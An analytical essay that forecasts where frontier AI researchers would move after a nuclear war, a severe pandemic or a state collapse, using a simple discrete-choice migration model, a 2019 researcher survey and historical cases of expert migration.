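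Suppose three destinations, A, B and C, have invented scores (V) of 2, 1 and 0. Then exp(V) is 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. If A closes its border, B gets 73% and C gets 27%. If A stays open but the journey there becomes dangerous enough to lower its score to 0, B gets 58% and A and C get 21% each.

Staying at home can also be an option. If it has a score of 3 in the original example, 64% stay, and 24%, 9% and 3% go to A, B and C. When A closes, the share who stay rises to 84%. So when a favourite destination closes, most of the people who would have gone there may stay at home.

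*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of the peacetime scores. It reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. Of those living outside the United States, 58% saw at least a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. The figures were 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada, 25% for Switzerland and 16% for France. China was much less popular overall, but 53% of those with a first degree from China thought they might move there. The model therefore needs separate scores for people of different origins.

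Professional opportunities were important to 91% of the respondents, and ease of immigration to almost half. These answers are seven years old, only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and few of them lived in China. A catastrophe would also change the scores, since a city such as San Francisco would lose its appeal if it had no electricity.

The model wrongly assumes that when A closes, B and C gain in proportion to their earlier shares, however closely each resembles A. If A were the United States, B Canada and C the Emirates, Canada would probably gain more than its proportional share, because it is a closer substitute. Migration economists have versions of the model that allow for this, but Beine, Bierlaire and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sampling of alternatives in migration aspiration models* that people substitute one country for another in ways too complex for even some of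 these versions to capture.

The example also treats each person's decision as independent, but whole teams might move together. For a lab of 50 people, it predicts that 33 go to A, 12 to B and 5 to C, but the head of the lab might negotiate with one government and take all 50 to B. The percentages might still be accurate over hundreds of labs, but there are only a few frontier labs, so a handful of decisions could determine where most of the people go.

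Early moves can influence later ones. Suppose B and C are equally attractive, and one admired team happens to choose B. If that adds a point to B's score, 73% of later arrivals will choose B too. Becker and colleagues found that dismissed German scholars often ended up near former colleagues, which is a reason to expect something similar among AI researchers.

People also plan ahead and move more than once. Beine and colleagues describe research finding that migration to Germany between 2006 and 2012 responded to expectations about the economy at home as well as to current conditions. A researcher might accept a post in Brazil mainly to get to Canada later, much as some German professors used Istanbul as a stepping stone. The formula also assumes that migrants choose where to go, but in 1945 the victorious armies often made that choice for them.

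### What states could offer or demand

The states most likely to recruit AI researchers differ in their compute, their laws and what they have done before.

| State | Compute | Legal route in | Power over people already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | By far the most in the world | O-1 visa for extraordinary ability | Can stop some foreigners from leaving; needs a new law to draft anyone |
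| China | About 11% of the world's | K visa, with no job offer needed | Exit bans, travel approval and compulsory civilian service in wartime |
| Britain | Small share | Global Talent visa, with no job offer needed | Emergency rules can restrict movement but cannot impose military service |
| Canada | 3.6 gigawatts of very large sites announced | Open work permits, as in 2023 | In some emergencies, can direct people to provide essential services they are competent to perform |
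| France | Small share, but plentiful nuclear power | Talent residence permit | The cabinet can requisition any person in a national emergency |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia | 8.5 gigawatts announced | Long-term visas | Most foreigners need a job or sponsor to stay |
| India | 5 gigawatts announced | Special status for people of Indian origin | Can withdraw passports on security grounds |

The gigawatt figures come from Europe 2031 and are plans, some of which will never be built.

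The United States has the best record of recruiting foreign experts after a war, and it can set aside its own visa rules for people it badly wants. Under Paperclip, the army sent recruits out of the country and back. In 1949 Congress gave the CIA a simpler method, which still lets the agency bring in up to 100 people a year, including family members, whom immigration law would otherwise exclude, if senior officials agree that it would serve national security. That limit is tiny compared with ordinary immigration, but it could cover the core staff of a frontier lab.

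The American government could also try to control the AI researchers already in the country. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes a scenario in which it and selected partners, such as Britain, gain a monopoly over AI talent and compute through nationalisation and regulation. Governments could take over data centres more easily than they could make researchers work in them.

China has done much better at keeping researchers than at attracting foreigners. In a crisis it would have the strongest legal powers to keep its own people from leaving, and a good chance of recruiting Chinese-trained researchers working abroad. It would struggle to attract a Canadian or a German, who would probably not speak Chinese and might fear being unable to leave.

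Britain and Canada would appeal to many of the people the United States could not keep. London has a large group of frontier researchers, and the work permits Canada offered to H-1B holders in 2023 ran out almost immediately. But both countries detained refugees in 1940, including Klaus Fuchs, so they might not welcome foreign researchers during a war even if they do in peacetime. France was less concerned with procedure than its allies when it hired German engineers after 1945, and its government could compel people to work more easily than Britain's could.

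The Gulf states have money, land and energy, and the Carnegie Endowment ranks the Emirates and the United States as the most competitive places for data centres. But the Gulf states import most of their food and depend on foreign chips, and Iran has already hit data centres there. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI*, written in April 2026 while the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively closed to shipping, warned that a long closure could disrupt the supply of compute. The Gulf might therefore be a good refuge from a collapse in America, but not from a wider war.

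India's advantage is that many people who trained there work for foreign AI companies. It has also recruited displaced experts before, including the aircraft designer Kurt Tank after he left Argentina. But few AI workers in India have trained a frontier model.

Smaller states could still matter, because AI talent, strictly defined, is a small group. Turkey hired about thirty German professors in a single negotiation in 1933. Switzerland already has many AI researchers and was almost as popular as Canada in the 2019 survey. Singapore has the densest AI workforce, but it imports nearly all its food. Australia and New Zealand produce far more food than they need and are a long way from likely targets, but they have much less AI industry. Brazil has food, hydroelectric power and 2.5 gigawatts of announced data centres. Any of these countries could house a displaced team, but they would need to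 find chips to keep it.

### A nuclear war that spares the main AI countries

If India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war while the United States, China and Europe remained intact, the frontier labs would still have their staff and data centres, so most AI talent would stay where it was. The migrants would be South Asian engineers, especially those with relatives or employers abroad. Bengaluru has many AI professionals, but few design the most capable models.

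The United States would probably attract the most experienced Indian AI engineers. Many people in its AI workforce trained in India, so many survivors would know someone there who could recommend them. American companies could also move staff from damaged Indian offices to London, Toronto or Singapore, which would be quicker than getting them American visas. The Gulf could also attract some, because it is close and already has millions of Indian residents. China would have little to offer most of these engineers, who have few ties there.

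Engineers without a passport, a visa or the money to leave would be stuck, as would many who were caring for injured relatives. Even those with a job offer in the United States would need a visa, and the American visa offices in Delhi and Mumbai might no longer exist. The Indian government would also want its remaining engineers to restore communications and power, and it could withdraw the passports of those it considered essential.

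Smoke from burning cities is the biggest threat to this forecast. It could block sunlight and reduce harvests far from the fighting for years, though scientists disagree about how much. Rich countries that were short of food might close their borders to tens of millions of refugees, including machine-learning engineers. American consuls were similarly unwilling to give Germans visas during the Depression.

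### A nuclear war that destroys the leading labs' cities

If San Francisco, Seattle and London were destroyed, many of the people who can build a frontier model would be dead. Much of the compute might survive, because the largest data centres are often far from the labs. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, is about 2,000 kilometres from its San Francisco headquarters.

Most surviving American researchers would probably move within the country, to wherever the government had working chips and could protect them. The Soviet Union similarly moved more than 1,500 factories and many of their workers east in 1941 to escape the German army. A government that feared losing its remaining experts to a rival would also have a strong reason to stop them from leaving, even if it had no immediate use for them.

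*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models attacks on data centres and chip factories, and suggests why a government might gather its researchers in one place. It estimates that even extensive attacks would delay the most advanced AI by only about one to five years. The delay would be much shorter if the state gave the leading lab 90% of the surviving compute. In some of the milder attacks, the lab could end up with more compute than before.

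These estimates are much too optimistic for a full nuclear war. The model covers only the loss of compute, so it assumes the researchers survive. It also assumes the damaged country keeps building data centres as planned, but a country that had lost its biggest cities would have neither the staff nor the money to do so.

Other states could most easily recruit researchers in the labs' foreign offices. An Anthropic or OpenAI researcher in Zurich or Singapore would have lost their head office and perhaps their salary, but would already have a home and the right to live there. The local government could keep a whole team by paying it and finding it chips. Researchers in the ruined countries would have to contend with blocked roads, fuel shortages and possibly exit controls before they could take up any offer.

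The country that gained most would depend on whether China had been hit. An undamaged China would have the most compute left outside the United States, working labs, and former classmates of many Chinese-trained researchers abroad. It could recruit those researchers more easily from Switzerland or Singapore than from Texas. If China had been hit too, India, Brazil, Australia and the Gulf states would have a better chance of attracting researchers than in peacetime, but they would have only the chips already on their territory. Britain and France are nuclear powers and likely targets in a war between NATO and Russia, and Canada would face fallout and refugees even if no bombs fell on it.

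For months or years, though, governments might care very little about AI researchers. They would need people to restore electricity, water and food supplies, and if the fighting continued, the army would get fuel and rations first. A researcher with hungry children would go wherever there was food, and might end up repairing telephone networks. Soviet officials offered scientists lard in Berlin in 1945, and a similar offer might attract researchers more than access to 10,000 chips.

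### A severe pandemic with closed borders

A pandemic would probably move far fewer researchers than a war. Their homes and computers would be undamaged, travelling would expose them to infection, and many could work remotely for their existing employers. The United States and China would therefore keep most of the AI researchers they had when borders closed.

Some researchers would be unable to reach the country where they planned to work or the one they came from. A doctoral student in Paris with an offer from California might wait two years for a visa. A foreign employee in San Francisco who lost a job could lose the right to stay and still be unable to get home. Even citizens whose country would admit them might not find a seat on a flight home. From late March 2020, China let each airline fly only one route to any given country, once a week.

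States could still bring in a few people they particularly wanted. In May 2020 New Zealand, whose border was closed to almost all foreigners, let in James Cameron and more than 50 others to continue filming the *Avatar* sequels. A government could admit an AI team in the same way, using a chartered plane and two weeks of quarantine. Wealthy countries with few infections would be best placed to do this, and New Zealand, Australia or Singapore might attract researchers who wanted safety for their families as well as work.

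A pandemic would also make coercion easier to disguise, because a government could cite health grounds for refusing someone permission to travel. China already has a system for approving AI researchers' trips. Canada's emergency law allows the government to direct qualified people to provide essential services during an epidemic, but the government would have to argue that AI research was essential.

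Remote work was possible in 2020 because power stations, networks and shops kept operating. If a disease killed a tenth of the people it infected, technicians and drivers might refuse to go to work, and data centres would shut down for lack of staff or electricity. Researchers would then have less reason to stay near their employer and more reason to join relatives in the countryside. The experience of COVID-19 would help little in predicting what they did next.

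### A state collapse without war

Researchers would move most freely if a government failed while planes were still flying and the rest of the world was intact. This case is closest to the Soviet Union in 1991, and the choice model should work best here. A famous researcher would have offers from several countries, and the main obstacles would be visas and family.

The 2019 survey suggests that Britain, Canada and Switzerland would attract many of the AI researchers who left if the American government collapsed. China would be the obvious choice for some Chinese-trained researchers. Frontier labs could also leave as companies, which state-owned Soviet institutes could not do. An American lab with offices in London and Zurich could keep part of its staff together abroad, as Yandex's former parent did.

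Most of the world's AI chips would still be in the failing state, which would give researchers a reason to stay near them. But the chips could be moved. About 29,000 H100s fit in roughly 3,600 standard servers weighing some 470 tonnes, which a large cargo plane could carry in four trips. The new owner would still need cabling, cooling and a great deal of power, so a country that was still building a data centre but had already connected the site to the grid would have an advantage, as the United Arab Emirates might.

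Researchers without a foreign employer, savings or a well-known name would find it harder to leave. Others could be held by whoever had taken control of their area. A state governor or general with a working data centre would want its staff to stay, and might post guards to keep them there.

If China's government collapsed instead, its controls on researchers' travel could break down within days, leaving thousands of them free to accept foreign jobs for the first time. The United States would want to hire them, partly to keep them from working for rivals. It would also suspect some of them of spying, and its screening could take longer than getting a job offer from Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Many might stay in China anyway, as most Soviet scientists stayed home, particularly if their companies could still pay them.

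The weak point in this forecast is funding. The Soviet collapse left foreign donors unharmed, but a collapse in the United States would ruin banks, stock markets and the largest customers for AI worldwide. Labs in London and Toronto might then be laying off staff when the Americans arrived, and many AI researchers would look for whatever work paid, as Russian physicists did in the 1990s.
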